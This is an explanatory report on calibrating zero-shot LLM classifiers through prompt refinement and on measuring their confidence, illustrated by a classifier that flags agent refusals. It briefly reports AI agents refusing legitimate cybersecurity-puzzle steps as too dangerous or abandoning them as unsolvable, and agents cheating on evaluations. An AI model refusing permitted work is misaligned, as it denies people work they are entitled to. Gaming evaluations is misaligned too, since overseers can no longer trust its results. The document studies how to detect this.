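# Refining prompts to calibrate zero-shot LLM classifiers, and how far to trust their confidence scores

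## What a zero-shot LLM classifier is, and two meanings of calibration

A zero-shot LLM classifier is a large language model (LLM) that sorts texts into categories by following written instructions, called a prompt, with no training on labelled examples of the task. A person writes a prompt that defines the category and sends it to the model with a text, and the model returns a label. If some labels are wrong, the person can read the mistakes, rewrite the prompt and run the classifier again. This process is called prompt refinement.

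A model can also write a number beside its label, such as "95% confident". People use "calibration" to mean either getting the labels right or getting these confidence numbers right, and a classifier can do either one without doing the other.

### How the classifier works

An LLM handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and starts over. If *x* is the prompt and *y* is an answer made up of *T* tokens, the model gives that answer the probability

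$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training has fixed. For classification, *x* holds the definition, the permitted labels, an instruction about the form of the answer, and the text to classify. A small program then picks the label out of whatever the model has written. Nothing in this procedure changes θ. A new wording of the definition changes *x*, and with it the probability of each label.

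Conventional classifiers instead learn the category from examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announces two content moderation models, explains the difference. To build a conventional safety classifier, developers collect thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content, labelled under some policy, and train a model on them. The policy is not part of the model's input, so the model has to learn the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common, and developers must retrain it if the policy changes. The gpt-oss-safeguard models take the policy and the content as two separate inputs and return a conclusion with the reasoning that led to it. OpenAI trained them to apply policies in general, and developers supply the particular policy with each request, so they can change it by editing its text.

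OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its policy-reading models. The policy-reading models are also slow and expensive enough that the company uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content they should assess. In *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, Cook and Song (2026) likewise cite evidence that small models with task-specific training often beat much larger zero-shot ones. They think zero-shot classification makes sense where labelled data are scarce or the set of labels keeps changing. Many users reach the model through a company's programming interface, where further training is often impractical or impossible (*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, 2025), so the prompt is the main thing they can change.

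Besides content moderation, the method has become common in research annotation, where social scientists label thousands of texts for stance, emotion or ideology. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, ran 19 LLMs zero-shot on 18 such tasks, with 7,977 items in total, and compared them with an older model trained separately for each task. They scored the models by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines precision and recall, two measures defined below. On detecting misinformation, the best LLM scored 83.9 and the trained model 81.6. On rating empathy in peer-support conversations, the trained model scored 71.6, while the best LLM scored 31.4, slightly below the 33.3 expected from random guessing. Performance on one task is therefore a poor guide to performance on another. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) reaches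 a similar conclusion from two social-science tasks, one of which was sorting the titles of congressional bills into 21 topics. Accuracy did not rise steadily as the prompt supplied more context, and the paper recommends a separate validation for each use.

A third use is reviewing transcripts from AI agents, systems that use tools and work through many steps on their own. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide led by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, describes one such review. Agents had scored unexpectedly low on a set of cybersecurity puzzles. The team looked at some transcripts and found agents declining key steps as too dangerous. A keyword search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" caught a few cases but missed refusals that were worded differently. The team therefore wrote definitions of several kinds of refusal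 and had an LLM apply them to whole transcripts.

A model does not always apply the definitions in its prompt. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* by shuffling definitions among labels. If the definition of a march is placed beside the label "rally", for example, a model that follows the definitions should label marches "rally". On news reports of American protests, the open model Mistral-7B gave the label that matched the shuffled definition in 10.75% of cases and the original label in 55.8%. On sentences from party platforms, with 49 categories, the figures were 3.24% and 30.25%.

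Mistral-7B is small and old by current standards, and the test is harsh because it requires the model to use familiar words in the wrong sense. Mishra and colleagues note that the test does not measure how well a model adopts a new boundary for a category, which is the usual aim of prompt refinement. The result is still a reason for caution, because a model can get the obvious cases of a label such as "refusal" right from the name alone. Good results on those cases are therefore weak evidence that the model is using the definition.

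### A first prompt and its errors

The following example is invented, and so are all its numbers. A team wants to flag transcripts in which an AI agent refuses part of its task. People have read 200 transcripts and settled on a correct label for each one, the gold label. Of these transcripts, 50 contain a refusal and 150 do not. They form the development set, the labelled examples whose errors the team will read and use to revise the prompt. The team runs its first prompt and compares the classifier's labels with the gold labels in a table known as a confusion matrix:

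| | Classifier: refusal | Classifier: no refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gold label: refusal** | 35 true positives | 15 false negatives | 50 |
| **Gold label: no refusal** | 30 false positives | 120 true negatives | 150 |
| **Total** | 65 | 135 | 200 |

A false positive is a transcript that the classifier wrongly placed in the category, and a false negative is one that it wrongly left out. Four rates follow from the counts:

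- Precision, the share of flagged transcripts that do contain a refusal: 35 / (35 + 30) = 35/65, or about 54%.
- Recall, the share of transcripts with a refusal that the classifier flagged: 35 / (35 + 15) = 35/50, or 70%.
- False-positive rate, the share of transcripts without a refusal that the classifier flagged anyway: 30 / (30 + 120) = 30/150, or 20%.
- Accuracy, the share of all labels that match the gold label: (35 + 120) / 200 = 155/200, or 77.5%.

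Accuracy, the simplest measure of label agreement, is how often the classifier's labels match the gold labels. Here it makes the classifier look better than it is, since a program that always answered "no refusal" would score 75% on this set. Precision and recall show the problem more clearly: nearly half of the flags are false alarms, and the classifier misses three in ten refusals. Researchers often combine precision and recall into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 0.61 here. (Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each category.) Dubois and colleagues report an F1 of 0.998 for classifying whether an agent refused. The invented classifier starts out much worse than a good real one so that there are errors to study.

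Precision also depends on how common refusals are in the set, because it is calculated from both rows of the table, while recall and the false-positive rate each use only one. If the team ran the same classifier on a set with a smaller share of refusals, and the error rates within each row stayed the same, precision would fall.

### What people mean by calibration

People who work on prompts often use "calibrating" a classifier to mean revising its instructions until it assigns the intended labels. *Intent-based Prompt Calibration* (Levi, Brosh and Friedmann, 2024) uses the word this way for a system that looks at the confusion matrix and the misclassified cases, writes a new prompt, and repeats the process until the prompt matches the user's intent. Dubois and colleagues do the same on a smaller scale. While checking their results, they noticed agents that gave up on a puzzle and declared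 it unsolvable, so they "calibrated" the classifier by adding such cases to the definition of an indirect refusal. OpenAI described a similar loop for its moderation policies in 2023. All of these methods aim for label agreement and don't require probabilities, so even a classifier that outputs only labels can be calibrated in this sense.

Statisticians mean something else. For them a predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 predictions, each made with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should turn out correct. In symbols, with Ŷ for the predicted label, Y for the true one and P̂ for the confidence attached to the prediction, perfect calibration requires

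$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The idea comes from older work on forecasting, and one of the standard measures dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts. Guo and colleagues brought it to wide attention in machine learning by showing that the neural networks of the time were more accurate than their predecessors but less well calibrated. When the two senses of calibration need to be distinguished, this one is usually called probability calibration.

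Probability calibration describes groups of answers. A single answer can't be right 80% of the time, so "80% confident" can be checked only across a group of answers with that score. Calibration also depends on the gold labels, which determine which answers count as right. Ibrahim and Zaki make this point about their own results, which come from measuring calibration against one agreed label per item on questions where trained annotators disagree. If a team redefines "refusal" and some gold labels change, it must measure calibration again, even if the model's scores stay the same.

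Older work on prompting uses "calibration" in a third sense. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that GPT-3, an early LLM, was biased towards certain answers whatever the input, such as those near the end of the prompt. They replaced the text to be classified with a meaningless input such as "N/A", recorded the probability the model gave each label, and fitted a correction that made all labels equally likely for that input. Average accuracy rose by up to 30 percentage points. The purpose was to get more accurate labels, although the procedure adjusts probabilities and so resembles calibration in the statisticians' sense.

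### Measuring confidence

To measure probability calibration, a team needs a confidence *pᵢ* and an outcome *yᵢ* for each answer. The confidence is between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) observe in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that most existing benchmarks already supply both. In the invented example, suppose the model writes "95%" beside each of its 200 labels. An answer is right if it matches the gold label, whether that label is "refusal" or "no refusal", so 155 answers have outcome 1 and 45 have outcome 0.

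Models seldom give the same confidence score every time, but they can come close. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that stated confidence bunches at a few high values. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that average confidence was 88%, while 79% of answers were right.

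**Expected calibration error (ECE)** is the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy. To compute it, one sorts the *N* answers into *M* groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap within each bin, and weights each gap by the share of answers in that bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here acc(*Bₘ*) is the share of answers in bin *m* that are right, and conf(*Bₘ*) is their average confidence. In the example, all 200 answers fall into one bin, so ECE = |0.775 − 0.95| = 0.175. Because ECE uses the absolute value, it does not show the direction of the error. Michael and colleagues therefore also report average confidence minus accuracy, which here is +17.5 percentage points, so the model is overconfident. When scores vary more, ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Sanz-Guerrero and von der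 Wense complain that researchers rarely justify this choice.

**The Brier score** needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Each right answer at 95% contributes (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 and each wrong one contributes (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025. The total is (155 × 0.0025 + 45 × 0.9025) / 200, or about 0.205. Lower is better. For a model that states the same confidence *q* on every answer and has accuracy *a*, *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) gives the shortcut BS = *q*² + *a*(1 − 2*q*), which one can rearrange as

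$$\mathrm{BS} = a(1-a) + (q-a)^2.$$

The second term is the penalty for stating the wrong number. It is zero only when *q* equals *a*, so a model that can state only one number gets its best score by stating its true accuracy. Statisticians call a measure a proper scoring rule if honest probabilities earn the best expected score.

**AUROC**, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a right answer, picked at random, received higher confidence than a wrong answer picked at random. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) spells out the convention for ties, which count as half:

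$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(s^{+} > s^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^{+} = s^{-})$$

Here *s*⁺ is the confidence of the right answer and *s*⁻ that of the wrong one. The example has 155 × 45 = 6,975 such pairs. All of them are ties, so AUROC is 0.5, the value for scores that carry no information. (Researchers also use AUROC to measure how well a score separates one category from another, which is a different question from whether it separates right answers from wrong ones.)

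The same arithmetic appears in Cook and Song's results. When a method gave no confidence score, they recorded every answer as 100% confident. With *q* = 1, both ECE and the Brier score equal the share of wrong answers. Their averages for plain label output, across nine models and five datasets, are 0.724 for accuracy, 0.276 for both ECE and the Brier score, and 0.500 for AUROC.

Now suppose that the invented model wrote "77.5%" on every answer instead of "95%". Stated confidence equals accuracy, and ECE drops to zero. By the definition above this is perfect probability calibration, yet the scores are no help to anyone deciding which labels to check, because every right answer and every wrong answer carries the same number. *CALIBER* (2026) warns against reporting ECE alone for this reason. Compare a third version of the model, with the same 155 right answers, that writes "95%" on 100 answers,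 of which 95 are right, and "60%" on the other 100, of which 60 are right:

| Confidence the invented model writes | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on every answer | 0.175 | 0.205 | 0.50 |
| 77.5% on every answer | 0 | 0.174 | 0.50 |
| 95% on half the answers, 60% on the other half | 0 | 0.144 | 0.75 |

The last two rows have the same ECE, but only the last row's scores help the team find errors. There, a reviewer who rereads only the 100 answers marked "60%" will find 40 of the 45 errors. In the middle row, the reviewer can do no better than pick transcripts at random, and 100 of them would turn up about 22 errors.

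AUROC, by contrast, doesn't detect miscalibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If the third model wrote "99%" and "90%" in place of "95%" and "60%", its AUROC would stay at 0.75 while its numbers became badly overconfident. The Brier score responds to both faults, but it combines them into one figure that also changes with accuracy. Suppose a revised prompt raised the invented classifier's accuracy from 77.5% to 90% while the model still wrote "95%" every time. ECE would fall from 0.175 to 0.05 and the Brier score from 0.205 to about 0.093, which looks like a large improvement in the confidence scores. But AUROC would still be 0.5, and the scores would still not help identify which labels were wrong.

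## Defining the category and building a labelled set

Precision, recall and every measure of confidence described above depend on gold labels. Before a team revises its prompt, it has to write a definition of the category and have people use it to label a sample of transcripts. It also has to decide which labelled transcripts it may look at while revising.

### Writing the definition

Social scientists call the written rules for a set of categories a codebook. An entry usually holds a definition, rules for what to include and exclude, and some examples. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, use this structure to check published codebooks for faults, and *Who Writes the Codebook?* (2026) asks for the same fields when an LLM drafts the codebook. A first entry for the refusal classifier, invented like the rest of that example, might look like this:

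| Field | Entry for "refusal" |
|---|---|
| Unit | The whole transcript. One refusal anywhere in it is enough. |
| Definition | The agent declines to attempt a step that its task requires. |
| Include | Open refusals, such as "I won't run this"; dropping a step untried and calling the task impossible. |
| Exclude | Attempts that fail; warnings after which the agent carries out the step anyway. |
| Unclear cases | Mark "unclear" and note which rule failed to settle the matter. |

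The unit matters because an agent may refuse in one message and comply three messages later. Annotators who label single messages would record both, but those who label the whole transcript need a rule for which one counts. This entry counts the refusal. Codebooks for news events face a similar problem. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tests LLMs on a codebook that treats a hunger strike as a threat when someone announces it, as a protest when they carry it out, and as yielding when they end it.

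A prompt that asks only "Is this a refusal?" does not define what counts as one. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, distinguish such a bare label from a dictionary definition and from a stipulative definition, which someone writes for one particular purpose. They compared four real codebooks for "protest". One requires at least three participants while another sets no minimum, and they differ on whether labour strikes count. A report of angry youths smashing shop windows is a protest under some of these codebooks and not under others, and none of them is more accurate than the rest. Human annotators used to expose such gaps by asking whether strikes count, but an LLM returns a plausible label without asking.

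A gap in the definition also produces errors in the gold labels, and later corrections can't remove them. Halterman and Keith simulated a study meant to measure only the effect of peaceful protests, which was small and positive, while violent events had a strong negative effect. When the codebook excluded violence, 1,000 human labels were enough to correct for the errors in 10,000 LLM labels. When the codebook did not mention violence, the corrected estimate stayed biased however accurate the LLM was, because the human labels also counted violent events.

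Annotators settle some rules in conversation and never write them into the codebook. Tai and Li describe a codebook for how politicians claim credit after European summits. After several rounds of training, its original coders reached an agreement of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. An LLM, like the independent coders, has only the written instructions. Halterman and Keith therefore propose testing a finished codebook by checking that two experts, working separately and using only its text, agree almost perfectly.

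Catch-all categories need particular care. One codebook that Tai and Li examined sorts reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve types, and it defined "Other" as events that fit nowhere else. The open model Llama-3.3-70B correctly labelled only 42% of the "Other" cases in their development set. Tai and Li replaced the definition with two positive conditions, one being that the report says too little about the perpetrator and target. They also tightened the neighbouring definition of assassinations, so that a body with bullet wounds counted only with some sign that the killers had singled out the victim. On new reports, the F1 score for "Other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54.

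More detail usually helps, within limits. In tests of four small open models, He and colleagues measured an average macro-F1 of 0.457 with only the label names, 0.574 with short definitions, and 0.633 with worked examples and rules for easily confused categories. Yet reversing the order of the entries in the fullest version changed 21.2% of the predictions, though a stronger model may be less sensitive to order. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found that a clearer and longer codebook brought most recent models closer to human coders but made two of the weakest perform worse. A team should therefore test its codebook on the model it intends to use.

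### Labels from two or more annotators

At least two people should label each transcript without consulting each other. How often they agree shows how well the definition works, before any model is involved. The simplest figure is the share of transcripts on which their labels match, but two people who both say "no refusal" nearly every time will match often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

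$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here *Pₒ* is the observed share of matching labels, and *Pₑ* is the share expected if each annotator kept the same label counts but assigned the labels at random. Suppose two annotators read the 200 transcripts of the invented development set. Both mark the same 40 as refusals and the same 140 as free of refusals. Of the other 20, the first annotator alone marks 12 as refusals and the second alone marks 8. Observed agreement is 180/200, or 0.90. The first annotator marked 52 transcripts as refusals (26%) and the second 48 (24%), so chance agreement is 0.26 × 0.24 + 0.74 × 0.76, or about 0.625. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or about 0.73. The two then discuss the 20 disputed transcripts and call 10 of them refusals, which gives the 50 refusals and 150 other transcripts in the confusion matrix above.

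Researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha when there are more than two annotators or some labels are missing. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. The 0.78 and 0.43 above are alpha values.

Both statistics fall sharply when a category is rare. In the second row of this table, the same two annotators read a random sample with few refusals, and again disagree on 20 transcripts, 10 each way:

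| Invented set of 200 | Both say refusal | They disagree | Both say no refusal | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development set | 40 | 20 | 140 | 90% | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Random sample | 5 | 20 | 175 | 90% | 0.28 | 0.88 |

Real studies show the same pattern. Nakamura and colleagues had three people label texts from 14 political science studies. In four of the studies, where fewer than 14% of labels were positive, raw agreement was above 85% and alpha was below 0.45. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), kappa was zero wherever one annotator gave every item the same label. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside the corrected figures for this reason, and mentions refusal as a label that can be "no" for nearly every item.

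Some researchers switch to Gwet's AC1, shown in the last column of the table, which stays high when labels are skewed. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) repeats a warning that AC1 is not a drop-in replacement for kappa, because it assumes a different model of chance agreement. In the random sample, the two annotators flagged 25 transcripts between them, but both flagged only 5 of those, so they do not share an idea of what a refusal is. Kappa reflects this disagreement, but raw agreement and AC1 obscure it. It is safest to publish the counts as well as the statistic.

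No value of kappa is good enough for every purpose. In *Counting on Consensus*, James (2026) notes that the familiar scales from "poor" to "almost perfect" are not generally accepted, and recommends reporting a confidence interval. Nakamura and colleagues found that with 100 texts and a rare label, changing a single label can change alpha a great deal.

Annotators usually settle their disagreements by discussion, as those in *Move Fast and Mend Things* did, or hand them to a third person. Agreement has to be calculated from the labels they assigned before any disagreements were settled. Any rule that settles a dispute should go into the codebook, or it becomes another convention that the model isn't given. Even settled labels can be inconsistent. In the Pakistan data, Tai and Li found nearly identical reports of security forces destroying the houses of suspected militants under two different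 labels. They didn't change the codebook for these reports, because no wording could have reproduced both labels.

### When informed people disagree

Discussion resolves disagreements between annotators when one of them has made a mistake or the codebook has a gap. Some transcripts still have two reasonable readings afterwards. Suppose an agent finishes a security test except for one step, which it leaves for a human with a note explaining why. Five careful annotators read the transcript, and three call it a refusal. A classifier that gives one label will agree with at most three of the five, whatever its prompt.

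Many of the apparent errors of LLMs occur on texts like this. Nakamura and colleagues compared 13 models with each of their three coders in turn. In the seven studies with higher human agreement, the models matched the coder on about 89% of texts where the other two coders agreed with each other, and on 66% where they disagreed. The coders were the paper's authors, working without training or discussion, so a trained team would probably have disagreed less often.

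Researchers differ on how much of this disagreement a better codebook can remove. Halterman and Keith consider only tasks where a complete codebook fixes one right answer for every text. Nakamura and colleagues think that any codebook that is both usable and valid leaves some ambiguity. On one task in their experiment, clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases raised agreement among the three coders from about 0.27 to 0.64, so the original wording had caused much of the disagreement, but not all of it. A team can run the same check by rewriting the codebook entry and labelling again. It then has three options for the disagreement that remains.

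When raters disagree, one option is to force a single label, by majority vote or by decree. Precision and recall then keep their simple definitions, but a three-to-two case counts the same as a unanimous one. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied how forced labels affect the choice between models. A rater who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable but must pick one may lean differently from a model in the same position. In a test on toxic comments, the model that looked best against forced labels performed up to about a third worse than the one they selected after allowing for such cases.

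The team can add an "unclear" label for doubtful transcripts and leave them out of precision and recall, provided it reports how many there are. It can also use the label to report a range. If 200 random transcripts contain 8 clear refusals and 4 unclear cases, refusals make up between 4% and 6% of the sample, depending on how the unclear cases are counted. Nakamura and colleagues develop bounds of this kind, and warn that coding every unclear case as "no" can raise agreement while making the measurement less valid. But "unclear" needs a rule of its own, as "Other" did, or annotators will use it to avoid hard decisions.

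Finally, the team can keep the whole spread of judgments, which *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes as a growing practice in research on language. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, scores classifiers this way. If *qᵢ* is the estimated probability that item *i* belongs in the category, given its annotators' votes, the expected counts are

$$\mathbb{E}[TP] = \sum_{i\,\text{flagged}} q_i, \qquad \mathbb{E}[FP] = \sum_{i\,\text{flagged}} (1-q_i)$$

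If *qᵢ* is the share of positive votes, flagging the three-to-two transcript counts as 0.6 of a true positive and 0.4 of a false positive. This method discards the least information, but it needs several annotators per item, and the study had three to six. Two annotators can only agree or split evenly, so an "unclear" label is more practical in that case.

### Finding enough examples of a rare category

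Suppose that 5% of the team's transcripts contain a refusal. This true share is called the prevalence, and like the other figures it is invented. A random sample of 200 then contains about 10 refusals. If the classifier finds 8 of them, its measured recall is 80%, but a classifier with a considerably different true recall could easily have scored the same. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

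$$\frac{\hat{r} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{r}(1-\hat{r})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where *r̂* is the measured recall, *n* is the number of refusals and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 8 out of 10 the interval runs from 49% to 94%. For 80 out of 100 it runs from 71% to 87%. What counts is the number of refusals, however many other transcripts the sample contains. An online tutorial, palewi.re's *Evaluation*, shows how easily one can miss this. It tests a classifier of payees on 168 hand-labelled records, of which 2 are bars. The classifier finds both, for a recall of 100%, and the interval for 2 out of 2 runs from 34% to 100%.

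Random sampling has no systematic bias, but annotators have to read many transcripts to find examples of a rare category. Finding 100 refusals at 5% prevalence would take about 2,000 transcripts. At 1%, 1,000 random texts yield about ten examples (Silcock and Löwe, 2026, *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*). Teams therefore look for faster ways to find examples. The invented development set must have been built in one of these ways, because a quarter of it is refusals.

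**Keyword search** finds the cases that use the expected words. Dubois and colleagues lost most refusals this way, as described above. The bias can also be hard to foresee. Silcock and Löwe give the example of searching for news about contraception with the term "birth control", which seems precise but returns articles that lean heavily towards Catholic views of the subject. If a team builds both its test set and its prompt around phrases like "I can't help with that", the classifier will score well on the refusals that are easiest to find.

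**Sampling by the classifier's own output** favours cases that the classifier flags or is uncertain about. A team that labels only flagged transcripts will never see a false negative, and its measured recall will be 100%. Sampling uncertain cases can miss a whole part of the category if the classifier is confidently wrong about it. Silcock and Löwe trained a small classifier to find hate speech against religious groups, starting from examples aimed only at Muslims, and then selected more comments to label. When they selected the comments the classifier was least certain about, the final classifier found 2% of the test comments aimed at other religions. Selecting comments unlike those already labelled raised this to 55%, with no significant loss in F1. On an easier task, sorting news by topic, almost every selection method recovered the missing part of the category. A zero-shot classifier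 does not learn from labels as these classifiers did, but the same selection could mislead a person revising its prompt.

**Synthetic examples**, which a model writes on request, take little effort to produce and can cover edge cases that real transcripts rarely contain. They reflect what the team thought to ask for and how the model writes. Because they aren't a sample of real transcripts, the team can't use them to estimate how often an error occurs in practice.

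A better way to use the classifier's output is to group all the transcripts by it and draw a random sample from every group. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested this on a model that gives each text a score. Its researchers took 60 texts from each of ten score bands, weighted the results by the size of each band, and repeated this 1,000 times. The average estimate of recall was 0.95, the same as under simple random sampling, but the spread of the estimates fell from 0.034 to 0.014.

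The team can calculate the weights only if someone has recorded the sampling rates. Suppose 2,000 of the invented transcripts include 100 refusals. At the first prompt's error rates, the classifier flags 450 transcripts, including 70 refusals, and leaves 1,550 unflagged, including 30 refusals. The team labels 200 from each group and finds about 31 refusals among the flagged and 4 among the unflagged. Without weights, recall is 31/35, or 89%. But each flagged transcript in the sample represents 2.25 transcripts and each unflagged one represents 7.75. Weighting by those numbers gives a recall of about 70%, which is the true figure. The weighted estimate is still imprecise because it rests on only four missed refusals.

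*AMLworld-Compact* (2026), which builds a small test set for detecting money laundering, states that this works only if every case has a known chance of selection greater than zero. Keyword search doesn't meet that condition, because a refusal that contains none of the keywords has no chance of selection, and weighting can't correct for its absence.

### Development, validation and held-out test sets

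A prompt revised to fix particular errors will do well on those errors, so the team divides its labelled transcripts into three sets before anyone studies the mistakes. It reads errors in the development set and revises the prompt in response. It uses the validation set only to compare candidate prompts and choose one. It doesn't use the held-out test set until the prompt is final, and it takes its published figures from that set. The validation and test sets have to be separate because the highest score among many candidates is usually partly due to luck.

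Papers use different names for these sets. Mishra and colleagues chose how many examples to show a model using what they call development data, which this report would call a validation set. Tai and Li call their final test set a "held-out validation" sample. The important distinction is whether anyone used a set's labels to make a decision.

The sets also need different kinds of samples. The development set is for finding errors, so a team can fill it with keyword hits, disputed cases and synthetic examples, as long as it doesn't report recall from that set. Nakamura and colleagues suggest starting with a small random sample and then adding texts on which several LLMs disagree, since these are most likely to expose gaps in the codebook. The test set has to represent the transcripts that the classifier will label, so the team should draw it at random or at known rates. *Measuring the Prevalence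 of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) follows this rule by using the same sampling scheme for the content it monitors and the examples it uses to measure its classifier's errors.

Tai and Li offer a rough guide to the size of the test set. Suppose a revision corrects *d* of the *n* examples in a category and spoils none. The gain in recall is *d*/*n*, with a standard error of about √*d*/*n*, so the gain is √*d* standard errors. To have about an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, one needs √*d* to be at least 2.8, or about eight corrected examples. If the error affects a share *p* of the category, then

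$$n \approx \frac{8}{p}$$

An error that affects 8% of refusals therefore requires a test set with about 100 refusals. The formula covers only recall, and a real revision usually also makes some correct labels wrong, which increases the number of refusals needed.

Near-copies can make the test set less independent of the development set. An agent may attempt the same puzzle fifty times and refuse in almost the same words each time. If those attempts are divided between the two sets, the test partly measures whether the prompt handles errors it was already revised to fix. Mishra and colleagues removed texts from their training pool that also appeared in the evaluation data. For agent transcripts, it is safer to keep all attempts at a task in the same set and, if the unit is a single message, to keep all the messages of a transcript together.

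## Revising the prompt by hand from false positives and false negatives

With gold labels for its development set, the team can see which transcripts the classifier gets wrong and change the prompt to correct those errors. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) is an early account of this method. Policy experts label a small set of examples according to a written policy. GPT-4 then applies the policy to the same examples without seeing the experts' labels. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasoning, look for ambiguity in the policy and clarify the wording. They repeat this until they are satisfied. OpenAI said the method cut policy development time from months to hours.

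People still follow much the same loop. The hard parts are working out why a label is wrong and noticing how an edit affects labels that were right.

### One round, step by step

1. Run the current prompt on every transcript in the development set. Save the prompt, the model's name and all the labels.
2. List the false positives and the false negatives separately, since they usually need opposite edits.
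3. Read each transcript on the lists and decide its label again from the codebook, before looking at the model's explanation.
4. Note the cause of each error and count how often each cause occurs.
5. Make one edit, aimed at the most common cause that an edit can fix.
6. Run the new prompt on every transcript, including those the old prompt got right, and compare the new labels with the old ones transcript by transcript.

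*Prompting in the Dark* (2025) shows that revising a prompt without gold labels can make it less accurate. Twenty people, nearly all graduate students, revised prompts that had GPT-4o rate the sentiment of tweets on a five-point scale. They could read the model's labels after each revision but had no gold labels to check them against. At the end, each person labelled 50 tweets by hand, and the researchers scored that person's prompts against those labels. Average accuracy went from 0.542 to 0.553 after four revisions. Accuracy rose for nine people, fell for ten and stayed the same for one.

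People seemed to do better when they had more cases to read in each round. Six of the ten people who received 50 tweets per round finished with a more accurate prompt than they started with, compared with three of the ten who received 10. Reading the model's explanations seemed to hurt. Two of the eight people who read them improved, compared with seven of the twelve who did not read them. Those who read explanations also agreed more with one another about the tweets, which suggests that the explanations pulled them towards the model's labels. These groups were small, and the people who read explanations started from higher accuracy, so chance may account for part of the difference. Still, it takes no extra work to decide on the right label first and then use the explanation to look for the cause of an error.

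It helps to make one edit at a time, because after two simultaneous edits nobody can tell which one changed the score. The working instructions in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), a project on correcting grammar, allow one new rule or one tightened rule per round, but not both. Reordering the rules also takes its own round.

### Four causes of a wrong label

Tai and Li trace disagreements between model and gold label to a clear rule that the model failed to apply, a distinction missing from the codebook, or an ambiguous or inconsistent gold label. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) also found texts that lacked the context needed to label them. They reviewed 50 of Mistral-7B's labels for reports of American protests and judged 24 correct. They attributed 13 of the others to the model's misreading, 5 to wrong gold labels and 1 to a faulty text. The remedy depends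 on the cause and isn't always a change to the prompt.

**The gold label is wrong.** If the codebook clearly supports the classifier's answer, the team should correct the gold label and leave the prompt alone. Teams tend to recheck only the gold labels that the classifier disagrees with, so every correction raises the classifier's score. They should also recheck a random sample of the labels it agrees with, because the classifier and the annotators may have made the same mistake.

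**The definition has a gap.** If two careful people can't settle the label from the written rules, the team has to decide, write the decision into the codebook, relabel every affected transcript, and then add the rule to the prompt. In a simpler case, the codebook already has the rule but the prompt leaves it out.

Disagreement between models can help find gaps in a prompt. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had several LLMs review transcripts for signs that agents had cheated on evaluations. It looked for "threshold" cases on which the models disagreed and rewrote the rules that turned out to be unclear. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses such disagreement to choose which cases experts should read when gold labels are scarce.

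**The rule is in the prompt, but the model doesn't follow it.** One of Halterman and Keith's codebooks has a category for support of the welfare state that explicitly excludes education. Mistral-7B still gave that label to a sentence supporting more education funding. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) tried to plant false rules in the prompts of two small models, such as treating a week as six days. Only one of the ten rules tested, rounding arithmetic results to the nearest ten, lowered accuracy by the 30 points the experiment required. The models ignored rules that contradicted what they had learned about dates, counting and directions.

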